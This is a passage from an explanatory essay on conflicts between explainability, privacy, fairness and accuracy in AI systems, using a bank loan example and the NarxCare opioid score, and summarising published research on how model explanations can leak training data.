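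Petersen first asks whether the conflict is superficial, meaning it disappears once people specify what they mean by accuracy or transparency. If it doesn't, the conflict is genuine, and Petersen discusses three responses.

Decision-makers can accept that the conflict is irresolvable. Beauchamp and Childress think people sometimes have to choose even though neither option is morally preferable. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse thinks both options may be right. But it is hard to know when a conflict is really irresolvable. Hursthouse advises thinking very hard before concluding that it is, and Petersen asks whether that means an hour's thought or ten papers' worth of reading. Petersen's own standard is a democratic process in which everyone the technology affects is heard, and scholars, the public and parliament debate the values at stake.

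Even then, somebody has to set a policy. Hursthouse says that a virtuous person would not toss a coin. Petersen is less sure, since tossing one might be acceptable if both options are right and delay would do more harm than either. Petersen also considers the political philosopher Will Kymlicka's suggestion that commissioners balance the values as best they can and check each recommendation against a full list of principles and stakeholders. Petersen finds this better than unguided judgement, although it leaves open what "balancing" means.

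The second response is to rank the values. John Rawls, for example, held that a society may not violate basic liberties such as freedom of speech for the sake of more equal opportunities. Petersen found no detailed ranking of this kind for AI. The closest was a European Commission statement that AI is a means to human flourishing, progress and innovation. On one reading, this puts those three aims above privacy and transparency, but it doesn't help when privacy and transparency conflict.

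A strict ranking would also be hard to apply. If privacy always came before explanation, the bank would have to withhold every explanation that added any privacy risk for even one borrower. Cresswell's rankings are more workable because they allow exceptions for large gains, but the organisation must then weigh the values again to decide whether a gain is large enough.

The third response is to reduce all values to one, as utilitarians do with well-being. Privacy and transparency then matter only as means to well-being, and the right design is the one expected to produce the most of it. Petersen replies that people disagree about what well-being is and which design would produce more of it, so privacy and transparency still conflict, now as means to the same end.

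Petersen grants that ranking and reduction do better in theory, but prefers acceptance for real decisions because it doesn't explain the conflict away. This argument is weaker against utilitarians than against people who rank the values. Two officials who both want to maximise well-being know what evidence would settle their disagreement, whereas two who think the values are incommensurable may have no such evidence to look for.

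The bank can accept that a conflict exists without having to choose at random. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. *Parity and the resolution of value conflicts in design* applies this idea to engineering and argues that three existing methods of handling value conflicts in design do not properly account for incommensurable values.

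In Chang's view, when options are on a par, the reasons that come from the options themselves do not settle the choice, but a person can create a new reason by making a commitment. The bank could commit itself to being a lender that explains its decisions and choose A for that reason. It could not use a commitment to justify a design that was plainly worse. Unlike a coin toss, a commitment also guides later decisions, since a bank committed to openness about loans has a reason to be open about mortgages.

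Chang's idea works best when people commit only themselves. Someone who decides to marry takes on the consequences personally, but a bank that commits itself to openness gives up some of its past borrowers' privacy without asking them.

### Who sets the weights and who bears the loss

Mittelstadt explains this problem by comparing AI with medicine, where professional codes and the law oblige doctors to put the patient first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe their main fiduciary duties (legal duties to act in someone else's interest) to their shareholders. Developers may also never learn how their decisions affected people, whereas doctors often see the effects of theirs. As a result, Mittelstadt writes, putting principles into practice is "a competitive, not cooperative, process".

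In the loan case, the developers work for a bank that has to pay for explanations and fears fraud. Past borrowers lose most under design A and refused applicants lose most under design B, but neither group helps choose *w*. A bank that wants to avoid awkward questions has a reason to set the weight of explanation below 3/7 and use the borrowers' privacy as an excuse. The calculation would be correct, but the bank would be serving its own interests while appearing to make a sacrifice for the borrowers.

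*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with government agencies, uses the term "values laundering" for hiding value choices behind an algorithm's apparent neutrality. It recommends that AI systems help officials see what they are deciding and leave the decision to them.

The people closest to the work may not think it is up to them to decide how much weight each value gets. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports interviews about AI in which participants consistently held other people and institutions responsible for making trade-offs. Even a participant with a senior post in AI policy described their job as passing information to the groups that would choose.

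However, outsiders can challenge explicit weights much more easily than an official's private sense of balance. If the bank publishes a weight of 0.3 for explanation, a refused applicant's lawyer can work out that the bank gives up a point of privacy only in return for more than two points of explanation, and can ask why.

Some critics of the European Guidelines wanted more weighing of principles for this reason. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, by Loi and co-authors, responded to the draft on behalf of the watchdog AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force. It pointed out that the draft's proposal for AI systems to record every decision and all the data behind it could expose the people concerned and might conflict with trade secrets or security. The draft offered no procedure for weighting the principles or settling disagreements about their priority.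 Loi and co-authors did not object to trade-offs as such, but they objected to leaving them to intuition. They asked the expert group at least to admit this limit and mention the need for ethical deliberation.

Loi also saw that publication might not be enough, because accountability is pointless if nobody has the information, skills, motivation and time to check whether AI systems do what they should. A lawyer can contest a weight of 0.3, but most people a bank turns down don't have a lawyer, and past borrowers may never hear that the weight exists.

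It would be better to involve the people affected before the bank fixes the weights. In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon reviewed 115 papers on medical AI and found 44 value conflicts. They describe two ways to involve people in such conflicts. In one, groups with different interests use weighted points to evaluate the options together. The other is a citizens' jury, which is much like the public deliberation that Whittlestone and colleagues want.

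Mittelstadt's remedies are also institutional, and include binding accountability structures, independent audits and possibly licences for developers of high-risk AI. The complaint about who sets the weights is therefore strong against a company that chooses them in private, but much weaker where the people who stand to lose can help set the weights or get them changed.

### When a measure takes the place of a value

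Contesting a weight is of little use if the score it multiplies measures the wrong thing. Mittelstadt warns that people may oversimplify difficult ethical debates to make the concepts computable. Suppose the bank's developers score privacy by how often a membership inference attack fails. They add noise to the model, the attack fails more often, and design A's privacy score rises from 3 to 6. But one past borrower complained that the bank had reused old loan records without asking. That complaint is about control over information, and the noise gives the borrower no more control, even though the privacy score has doubled.

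Ordinary people don't seem to divide up values as a scorecard does. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in mortgage lending, hiring, medical insurance or prison sentencing. Participants chose between pairs of drawbacks, such as more bias or less accuracy. To keep the questions simple, the researchers described bias as favouring one group over another. In one example, the favoured group was brunettes.

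In their written answers, participants used a much broader idea of fairness, which included privacy risks and how easily someone could manipulate the system. They also regarded unfair results as inaccurate. A bank that scores fairness, privacy and accuracy separately could therefore do well on all three and still fail to measure what its customers mean by a fair decision.

Measures of a single value, such as fairness, can conflict. Suppose 10% of the applicants in one group would default on a loan and 20% in another. In each group, the bank's system refuses 60% of those who would default, and half of the people it refuses would have repaid. By both measures it treats the groups alike. But out of 1,000 applicants in the first group, it wrongly refuses 60 of the 900 who would repay, or about 7%. Out of 1,000 in the second, it wrongly refuses 120 of 800, or 15%. Researchers have proved that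 no system can make all three measures equal across groups unless the groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, would keep all of these measures. They argue that each one expresses what some group of people means by fairness, so a developer who drops a measure leaves that group out. A single measure also captures only part of a concept, just as an IQ test captures only part of intelligence. And several measures are harder to game than one. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

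Dai and Xiao illustrate the practical benefits with a medical imaging model. Adding differential privacy to its training made the model about 2% worse on the original test data but 5% better on data from other hospitals, apparently because it could no longer rely on memorised details.

Dai and Xiao expect the objection that conflicting measures will confuse regulators, and reply that a regulator could set an acceptable range for each measure instead of demanding a perfect score on one. A study of 18 real datasets suggests that this is feasible. It allowed small differences between groups and found many models that were approximately fair by several measures that cannot all hold exactly. Dai and Xiao also propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet" to record what each measure covers, what it misses and whose values it reflects.

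At the bank, such a sheet could list the failure rate of attacks next to the share of past borrowers who had agreed to the reuse of their records. Readers would see that the noise had improved the first figure and left the second unchanged. The sheet is a good answer to developers who treat one number as a measure of a whole value, but it does less to address the lack of a common scale. Somebody still has to choose the acceptable ranges, and Dai and Xiao's formula for training a model on several objectives at once is itself a weighted sum.

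Some things that matter may also have no measure. A letter explaining a decision can list the right factors and still treat the applicant with contempt, and a developer who looks only at what is measured won't notice.

### What the bank still owes

A *moral remainder* is what someone who made a justified choice still owes to the value or person it went against. A doctor who rightly breaks a confidence, for example, still owes the patient something, perhaps an explanation and help with the consequences.

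A weighted total does not show this. With equal weights, design A wins by 6.0 to 5.5, as if its better explanations made up for the loss of privacy. That might be a fair description if the same person received the explanation and bore the risk, but here the applicant receives the explanation and past borrowers bear the risk. If the bank chooses A, it owes the borrowers at least a warning, and help if somebody identifies them. If it chooses B, it owes the applicant another way to challenge the refusal, such as a review by a loan officer. Either way, it has a reason to keep looking for a better design. Describing the choice only as "balanced" encourages the bank to skip these steps.

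Utilitarians can reject the complaint. If A produces the most well-being, the bank has done everything it ought to do, and regret is useful only if it makes the bank more careful next time. A utilitarian might still favour warning and helping the borrowers, but only because that would increase well-being further. Anyone who accepts irresolvable conflicts, as Petersen does, will find the complaint much harder to dismiss, because if neither design was morally better, choosing A can hardly have cancelled the borrowers' claim.

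*Responsible AI* (2026) goes further and argues that organisations make the tensions worse when they treat AI governance as a search for the best trade-off. It recommends that they manage the tensions as a lasting paradox instead. This may be good advice for a company that regards each conflict as closed once it has chosen a design. But the bank still has to choose a design, because its letter to the next refused applicant will have to follow one.

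Careful methods of making trade-offs do leave room for a remainder. Beauchamp and Childress require anyone who overrides a principle to minimise the bad effects of doing so, and the records that the European Guidelines call for could state who lost and what the developer will do for them. But the Guidelines provide for redress when a system harms people unjustly. If someone identifies a past borrower through a well-justified explanation, the borrower has suffered a real loss, but the bank can answer that the loss was not unjust.

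## The view that redesign or redescription can remove the conflict

If the bank still owes something to the borrowers it exposed, it has a reason to look for a design that exposes nobody. Some philosophers of technology base their whole approach on this reason. In their view, explanation and privacy conflict only because of how engineers have so far designed systems and defined the two values, and engineers can change both. A related argument is that the conflict may be misdescribed, because people see one measurement worsen as another improves and wrongly conclude that the values behind them conflict too.

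### An opioid score and a patient's pets

Van de Poel's lecture slides *Design for values* describe Kathryn, an American patient who could not get opioids because NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing them, rated her risk as high. Van de Poel thinks the score probably reflected medicine for her pets. A more explainable system might help avoid such mistakes, but it could also intrude on people's privacy.

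The known facts about NarxCare support only part of van de Poel's account. Bamboo Health makes the system, which processes records from state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions. According to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, 52 of 54 American prescription monitoring programmes have adopted it. Each patient gets separate scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants. The Florida Department of Health's *About NarxCare* tells patients that the scores depend on the number of prescribers and pharmacies, the dose, and any overlapping prescriptions. If a vet's prescriptions are in the database under the owner's name, the vet may count as one more prescriber. This makes the account plausible, but it is still a guess.

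Kathryn also had to guess, but privacy was not the reason. *Automated opioid risk scores* calls NarxCare a black box because its algorithm is proprietary. A list of the entries that raised Kathryn's score would have told her almost nothing about other patients. NarxCare's support page explains that the scores rank each patient against everyone in the state's database, but a rank among so many people reveals very little about any one of them. For explanations to patients, then, the conflict between explicability and privacy looks like what Whittlestone and colleagues call a false dilemma.

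A real conflict can arise when the explanation goes to a doctor or pharmacist, who may learn more about the patient than the treatment calls for. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) lists a feature called "Key Contributing Factors", which gives clinicians some insight into a separate overdose risk score. That score leaves out mental illness, breathing problems and past overdoses, which Bamboo Health says may also affect the risk. Adding them to the score might make the explanation more informative, but a pharmacist could then see a psychiatric diagnosis.

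### Four strategies for designers

In a handbook chapter, van de Poel (2024) describes four strategies for handling conflicts between values. Designers can look for the best design overall, accept any design that meets a minimum for each value, specify the values differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict.

Van de Poel illustrates the search for the best design by rating three options, giving privacy a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2. For NarxCare, a very private design might show a pharmacist only the patient's score, an intermediate design might add the main factors behind it, and a very explainable design might show every prescription that contributed to it.

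| Design | Privacy | Explainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very private | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| Middling | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Very explainable | 2 | 5 | 16 |

The very private design scores highest here, but the very explainable one would score higher than it if both values had the same weight. The middling design can't score highest with any weights, because it scores higher than the very private design only if explainability weighs more than privacy, and higher than the very explainable design only if privacy weighs more than twice as much as explainability.

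If the designers instead require a score of at least 3 for each value, only the middling design passes. The same scores lead to different designs under the two strategies, and people who think a pharmacist should see some information but not all of it have a reason to prefer minimums. Van de Poel suggests that the law might supply some of these minimums. But a design that meets them may still be worse than another the designers could have built.

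Respecification starts from the fact that designers always translate a value into norms for a particular setting, and those norms into design requirements. Two requirements can conflict even when the values behind them do not. Explainability, for example, could mean explaining how an algorithm learned, why it produced a certain output, or what the reasons for a decision were, and the explanation could be for a patient, a doctor or an auditor. Kathryn needed to know which entries had counted against her, but not how the developers had built the formula.

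Van de Poel also suggests asking which broader values privacy and explainability both serve, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm. If NarxCare sent the list of entries to Kathryn first, she could correct the record and decide what else to tell her doctor, both of which would serve her autonomy.

### Three conceptions of privacy

Privacy has several meanings too, and van de Poel distinguishes three. Suppose NarxCare tells a pharmacist that a patient's score is high because four doctors, one of them a psychiatrist, prescribed overlapping sedatives. Whether this explanation violates the patient's privacy, and how designers could prevent it from doing so, depends on the conception:

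- If privacy is *secrecy*, the patient loses some as soon as the pharmacist learns about the psychiatrist, however useful the information is. Designers can reduce the loss only by leaving out details.
- If privacy is *control*, the explanation is acceptable when the patient has freely agreed to it and a violation otherwise. Designers can ask for consent before showing it. But a monitoring programme that patients could leave at will would miss many of the people it was set up to find, so control also conflicts with the purpose of the database.
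- If privacy is *contextual integrity*, information should go only where the setting makes it fitting. A pharmacist who checks for dangerous combinations of drugs is a fitting recipient, but a police officer usually isn't. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* reports that the databases were open to law enforcement as well as to prescribers and pharmacists. Designers can restrict who sees the explanation and leave its content alone.

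The bank could face the same choice. Suppose its refusal letter says that a past borrower from the applicant's town, with similar income and debts, failed to repay. To keep the borrower's identity secret, the bank has to make the person unrecognisable. To respect the borrower's control over the information, it has to ask permission, and with permission it could print the name. To respect the context in which the borrower shared the information, it could show the comparison to a loan officer but not to the applicant, who might live next door to the borrower.

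A bank could abuse this freedom by picking whichever definition removes the conflict. For instance, it could define privacy as consent and put the consent in the small print of every loan contract. Van de Poel warns that respecification may relax values too far, and proposes asking whether meeting the new requirement still counts as respecting the value. Signing without reading the clause would fail this test, because control requires borrowers to know what they are agreeing to.

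### A duty to make both possible

When no honest definition removes the conflict, designers can try to invent something that does. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, argue that engineers have a duty to try. They start from Timur Kuran's definition of moral overload. A person has a set of feasible options and several values, each with a minimum that an option must meet. The options that meet every minimum form the *moral opportunity set*. If this set is empty, the person is in *moral overload*, because every available choice violates some value.

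The bank's design with full explanations scored 9 for explanation and 3 for privacy, while its design with brief explanations scored 5 for explanation and 6 for privacy. If the bank thinks it owes people at least a 6 on both, neither design meets that standard. The bank may choose well between them and still leave a duty unfulfilled. Van den Hoven and colleagues call the unfulfilled duty a moral residue, which is close to a moral remainder.

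Kuran described several ways people cope with moral overload. They make up for a lapse by doing more than they have to next time, rationalise the conflict away, avoid situations in which they would have to choose, or revise their values. Van den Hoven and colleagues find most of these unsatisfactory. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that changing a moral code to avoid dilemmas always makes it less demanding.

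They prefer a principle from the philosopher Ruth Marcus: people should act in such a way that, if they ought to do one thing and also ought to do another, they can do both. In symbols, with O for "it is obligatory that" and M for "it is possible that", the principle is

O((OA ∧ OB) → M(A ∧ B)).

The outer O makes the principle a duty about duties. If "possible" means only free of logical contradiction, whatever people ought to do is already possible. If it means feasible with present technology, people often have obligations that they cannot fulfil together, and the principle requires them to change that. They can do this by being careful about what they promise. Van den Hoven and colleagues add that they can also enlarge the set of options through innovation, which Kuran left out.

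One of their examples is a parent who has promised to go to the neighbours' party but has to look after a baby and can't find a babysitter. In ancient Greece the parent would have had to break one of the two obligations, but a baby monitor now lets the parent meet both. Similarly, a new method of explanation that scored 7 for explanation and 6 for privacy would end the bank's overload, and even one that scored 5.5 and 6 would reduce it.

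Van den Hoven and colleagues count an invention as moral progress only if it improves matters by every relevant value, and many inventions don't. Modern farming, for example, produces more grain per hectare but less per unit of energy. Inventions can also create new dilemmas, as prenatal tests did for parents who previously had no decision to make. And an invention may be a *technological fix*, which treats a social problem as a technical one. More productive farms will not end hunger if people go hungry because of how societies distribute food, income and land.

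A better explanation of NarxCare's scores could be a fix of this kind. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system's risk model from its technical specifications and tested it on prescription and insurance records. Precision, the share of flagged patients who were flagged correctly, was between 0.01 and 0.32, against a reported benchmark of 0.75. Bamboo Health's own model may do better than these reconstructions, and the company says that a peer-reviewed study has validated NarxCare. But if the score is anywhere near this unreliable, explaining it clearly would tell patients why they went without treatment and do little to get them treated.

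The people who use the score may also be part of the problem. Bamboo Health tells patients that nobody should treat the score as the sole reason for refusing a prescription. Yet Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) describes a 2023 petition to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which complained that NarxCare had kept patients from getting treatment they might need, and asked for its withdrawal from the market. The company replied that the system is exempt from FDA regulation because it makes no clinical recommendations.

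### Before the innovation exists

A bank that accepts the duty to innovate still has to decide what to write to the next applicant. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that weighing the values is sometimes the only option, so their argument supplements the methods for making trade-offs but can't replace them.

It is also hard to say when someone has broken this duty. Marcus's principle is regulative, meaning it sets an aim people may be unable to reach, so a bank that tries and fails to find a better method has done nothing wrong. But then the bank could release the design with full explanations, announce a research project and leave the borrowers exposed for ten years. For the duty to have some force, the bank would at least have to set aside money for the search, fix a date for reviewing the design and switch once a better method exists.

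The bank still owes something to particular people. Kuran's idea of compensation, doing more on the next occasion, works fairly well for a person who neglects a friend one week and makes time for the same friend the next, but it works badly for the bank because the next occasion involves somebody else. If this year's explanations expose one borrower, extra protection for next year's borrowers does nothing for that person.

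Sometimes the bank could have avoided the dilemma. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies the idea of moral overload to public health, argues that moral conflicts often result from recent bad decisions. For example, governments that had cut healthcare budgets made dilemmas in a pandemic more likely. Similarly, a bank that trained its system on details it didn't need has more to withhold when it explains a refusal. Deleting those details and retraining the system requires no new technology, so the bank can't blame a delay on the state of research.

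### When two measures conflict but the values need not

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that some apparent conflicts depend on taking measurements too literally. The paper examines the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability. Fazelpour rejects the common assumption, which the paper calls "direct correspondence", that a model that trades accuracy for interpretability also trades good decisions for understanding.

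In formal terms, a model is accurate if its error is at most a small amount ε above that of the best model the bank could train. If the bank insists on an interpretable model, it has to choose from a smaller set. The best model in that set can't beat the best model overall, but it may equal it. The bank faces a trade-off only if no interpretable model is accurate.

Suppose the most accurate model misjudges 8% of applicants and the bank will accept up to 9%. If the best interpretable model misjudges 8.5%, the bank can have both interpretability and acceptable accuracy. If it misjudges 11%, choosing it raises the error rate by three percentage points. Fazelpour gives three considerations that the bank should examine before it concludes that this increase would make its decisions worse.

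The first is *validity and relevance*, meaning whether the measures reflect what people care about. In one American case, developers used healthcare spending to measure how much care patients needed, but spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A correction that made such a model fairer could make it worse at predicting spending but better at its actual purpose, finding patients who needed care. Measures of interpretability can have the same problem. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that these came from a simple decision tree, although the simplicity was supposed to increase their trust.

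The next consideration is *compositionality*, the way a model works together with the people and systems around it. A less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions if people can check it more easily. Suppose an opaque model decides 92 of 100 loan applications correctly, and the loan officers who review its decisions catch one of the eight mistakes, bringing the total to 93. A simpler model gets only 90 right, but the officers understand it well enough to catch five of its ten mistakes, bringing the total to 95. This gain depends on how the officers behave, though. Fazelpour notes that some kinds of explanation have made experts rely more on a system's output and check it less carefully.

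The last consideration is *deployment dynamics*, or what happens after people start using the system. A bank might approve equal shares of two groups by lending to people who are unlikely to repay. Their defaults would damage their credit records and could widen the gap between the groups, so a policy that made lending fairer at first could make it less fair later. Changes after deployment can also favour a simple model. Developers who understand a model can find its faults and refine it, and it may become more accurate than an opaque model that was initially better.

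Fazelpour accepts that values can conflict, and identifies some conflicts that the formal trade-offs leave out. For example, an organisation that lets more people contest its decisions may make better decisions but take longer to reach them.

Fazelpour also says only that the considerations may apply to other formal trade-offs, so extending them to privacy and robustness is an inference, and it is stronger for some considerations than for others. Validity applies easily to privacy, since a bank can lower the success rate of attacks without giving past borrowers any control over their records. Deployment dynamics matter for robustness, because a model trained to withstand manipulated applications may look less accurate on old data but do better once fraudsters adapt.

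Compositionality helps with explanation much more than with privacy, because the people around a system can make up for a poor explanation but can't undo a disclosure. If the bank's letter is vague, a loan officer can fill in the missing details, so the applicant may lose little even if experiments show that private explanations are less informative. But if the letter reveals another borrower's debts, nothing can make the applicant forget them.

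### Models of cause and effect

*Position*, a machine-learning conference paper by Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), proposes a technical way to reduce several trade-offs at once. It describes fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability as requirements that a model's behaviour stay the same when something else changes. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age changes, privacy when one person's record is added to or removed from the data, and robustness when people use the model in a different environment. Explainability requires the output to ignore only irrelevant changes and to respond predictably to relevant ones.

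These demands conflict with accuracy because an accurate model uses any pattern that helps it predict. Binkyte and colleagues propose that developers draw a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which, and then block only the influences that are unfair, private or unreliable. They cite Tople and colleagues, who found that causal models are less vulnerable to membership inference and need less noise for the same level of differential privacy.

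Binkyte and colleagues' own evidence comes from a simulation of 6,000 patients in three hospitals, where the task is to predict who will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects readmission partly through laboratory results, which they treat as a legitimate influence, and partly through the type of insurance, which they treat as unfair. Each hospital's data also contains patterns specific to that hospital, which help with prediction but have no effect on patients' health.

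Researchers compared five methods. Adding noise to every input reduced accuracy and still let an attacker work out patients' insurance. Penalising differences between age groups made the model fairer but also suppressed the legitimate influence of laboratory results. A model that used only the laboratory results and the hospital, which were chosen using the causal graph, ranked first for accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge ranked first for robustness because it was trained on data from more hospitals.

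Binkyte and colleagues openly acknowledge that they built much of this success into their experiment. They measured explainability as the share of the model's behaviour that came from legitimate inputs, and the causal model used only legitimate inputs, so it scored perfectly by definition. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so dropping that variable improved both. The causal model also received the hospital's identity directly, while the other methods had to infer it from noisy data, which may account for part of its lead. They also gave the causal model the correct graph, which nobody in a real hospital could be certain of having.

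The privacy test is also of limited use to the bank. The simulated attacker saw the model's predictions and the patients' laboratory results but no explanations, so the test doesn't show whether a causal model would let the bank explain a refusal without exposing past borrowers. A causal model may still help, because it should rely less on accidental patterns in the borrowers' records and so reveal fewer of them.

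Even with a correct graph, the bank would still have to make a decision about values. Suppose some applicants missed payments because they were ill. The graph can show that illness leads to missed payments and that missed payments predict default, but not whether it is fair to count those missed payments against the applicants. Binkyte and colleagues accept that people may reject a causal influence as unfair even when it is real, and that some conflicts will remain for this reason.

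## How much explanations reveal about people

The bank faces a conflict between explanation and privacy only if its explanations reveal private information about someone. To test this, security researchers train a model on records they know, request explanations from it, and count how often they can use the explanations to work out something private. Some such attacks have recovered almost all of the training data, while others have done no better than guessing.

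### Whose data an explanation exposes

A loan model's *decision boundary* is the line between the applications it would approve and those it would refuse. Training tends to push this line away from the records the model learns from, because it penalizes uncertain predictions about them. A past borrower's record therefore often lies a little further from the boundary than the record of someone who wasn't in the training data, and explanations can reveal this difference.

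Some feature attributions measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Some inputs get large scores when an applicant is near the boundary between approval and refusal, where slightly more debt can change the decision, but all the scores are close to zero when the applicant is far from it. If an attacker submits a neighbour's details and gets back only small scores, the neighbour may be among the bank's past borrowers.

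A counterfactual shows the distance to the boundary more directly. Suppose similar refused applications would have succeeded with about €3,000 less debt, but the neighbour's would have needed €6,000 less. The neighbour's record is then unusually far from the boundary, which is again a hint that the bank trained its system on that record.

Both methods are forms of membership inference, so the people they expose are past borrowers, who never asked for an explanation.

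An explanation can also expose the applicant who requested it. The scores in a feature attribution depend on the applicant's income, debts and missed payments, so someone who gets hold of the letter may be able to infer those figures. This can happen even if the bank never trained its system on the applicant's record.

### Attributions and the number of inputs

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first extensive study of these risks. The attacker in the study had a set of records, half of them from the model's training data, and had to identify that half. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For each record, the attacker could see the model's prediction and a feature attribution.

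The main attack reduces each attribution to a single number, its variance. For scores v₁ to vₙ with mean μ, this is

Var(v) = (v₁ − μ)² + (v₂ − μ)² + … + (vₙ − μ)².

Scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 have a variance of 0.02, while scores of 2, −3 and 1 have a variance of 14. The attacker treats a record as part of the training data if its variance falls below a threshold. The attacker chooses this threshold by training *shadow models*, which imitate the real model on similar data, and checking which threshold works best on them. Three shadow models were enough to find a threshold that worked nearly as well as the best possible one.

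Shokri and colleagues tried this on six datasets. It worked on shopping records with 600 inputs per customer and on Texas hospital records with 6,170 inputs per stay. It did no better than guessing on American census records and on the records of diabetic patients, which had far fewer inputs. It also failed on two image datasets, because the variance differed widely between images.

The successful attacks were on models that had memorised much of their training data. The Texas model was right about 98% of the records it was trained on but only 52% of new ones, whereas the census model was right about 85% of both. When a model is about equally accurate on both kinds of record, an attacker has little basis for telling them apart.

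To isolate the effect of the number of inputs, Shokri and colleagues generated artificial records with between 1 and 10,000 inputs. Up to about 100 inputs, the attributions had almost no connection with membership. A connection appeared when records had thousands of inputs, then weakened as the number rose further and the model could no longer learn even its training data well. Records with more inputs lie farther apart, which leaves more room for the boundary to bend around any one of them, so single records matter more.

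This is fairly good news for the bank, because an application that lists income, debts and payment history is much more like a census record than a Texas hospital record. But if the bank added thousands of details from each customer's card payments to the model's inputs, it could no longer rely on the census result.

When the attacker also knew the model's *loss*, a measure of its error on a record, the explanation added nothing useful. But computing the loss requires the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid, which an outsider may not know.

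Shokri and colleagues also found that attacks on two popular methods, LIME and SmoothGrad, did no better than guessing. These methods build an attribution from the model's behaviour on many altered copies of the input. The researchers suspect that the copies are too unlike real data to reveal whether a record was in the training data, and they regard this as a possible flaw in the explanations. If a model refuses someone because it has memorised a similar case, a good explanation should reflect that. The bank therefore can't assume that a method explains the model well because it resists these attacks.

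### Explanations that show real records

An example-based explanation shows the training records that most influenced a decision. The bank might tell the applicant that the system relied mainly on five past borrowers and list their incomes and debts. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) describe explanations by example as natural for people to understand, whereas lay users struggle with feature attributions. But an explanation that shows real records directly discloses private data about the people in them.

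Shokri and colleagues tested such explanations on models trained on about 2,000 records each. They submitted every training record and checked whether it appeared in its own explanation. When explanations listed five records, 21% of the census records and 63% of the diabetic patients' records did. An attacker could be certain that these records were in the training set, because the explanation showed them. As training sets grew, the share of records exposed fell slowly, but the number of people exposed rose.

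An attacker doesn't need to know any records beforehand. Shokri and colleagues designed a sequence of queries that moves to regions where the records found so far have no influence, so new ones have to appear. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training images in a set of dog and fish pictures, but less than 5% of the census and patient data, which had far fewer inputs.

Unusual records were often more exposed, because a model can't learn much about them from other records. The table shows how often a record appeared when the explanation listed only the most influential one.

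| Data | Group | Share of the data | Exposed in the group | Exposed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish pictures | Pictures with birds | 0.6% | 64% | 16% |
| Diabetic patients | Children under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 33% |
| Census | Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 10% |
| Census | Black people | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Census | People under 20 | 5% | 0% | 10% |

The last two rows show that being in a minority doesn't always increase the risk. The census model had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 did. Age alone was nearly enough to predict their income, so the model could do so without memorising them individually. Some of the groups were also tiny. Children were 0.2% of the patients, so a training set of 2,000 would include about four. Shokri and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

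They still find the pattern troubling, since one purpose of explanations is to protect minorities from biased decisions. A bank that used example-based explanations might mainly expose past borrowers with rare circumstances, such as the only fisherman in the data. Neighbours could also recognise these borrowers most easily.

In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a counterfactual method that returns a suitable training record. Another method, NICE, can reveal a real record less obviously. It finds the most similar training record with the opposite outcome and copies its values into the applicant's record until the decision changes. If it copies every value that differs, the result is the other person's record.

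On census data with nine inputs, each NICE counterfactual exactly matched 0.76 training records on average. On credit data with 23 inputs, it matched almost none. Exact matches are probably more common with few inputs because more people share the same values, and a match that several people share doesn't point to one person. Still, an applicant who reads that an income of €41,300 and a debt of €8,150 would have been enough for approval may be looking at another customer's finances. The bank can avoid this by checking its counterfactuals against the training data before sending them.

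### The distance to a counterfactual

A counterfactual that matches nobody can still reveal how far a record is from the decision boundary. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents an attack that uses this distance. *Recourse* is advice on what people could change to reverse a decision against them. The attacker requests recourse once for each candidate, measures how far the recommended values are from the candidate's own, and compares this distance with those that shadow models produce.

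Pawelczyk and colleagues report what share of the training records the attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the other records. Random guessing would find 1% of the training records. The researchers prefer this measure to average accuracy because an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty is a serious threat, even if it is useless against everyone else.

They trained models on 5,000 records from each of three datasets and produced recourse in three ways: following the model's gradient, searching randomly, and using a generative model trained to produce realistic records.

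| Data | Gradient | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 1.35% | 3.72% | 5.13% |
| Census | 1.58% | 0.95% | 1.34% |
| Diabetic patients | 1.13% | 1.59% | No recourse found |

Most of these rates are close to 1%. The credit data, which is most similar to the bank's, had the highest rates, but only with some methods.

The 5.13% also came from the opposite of the signal Pawelczyk and colleagues had expected. With the generative model, training records had nearer counterfactuals than other records, apparently because such models tend to produce values close to their training data, so the researchers reversed their rule for this method. A real attacker would need to know how the bank produces its recourse to do the same, and the study assumes the attacker knows this.

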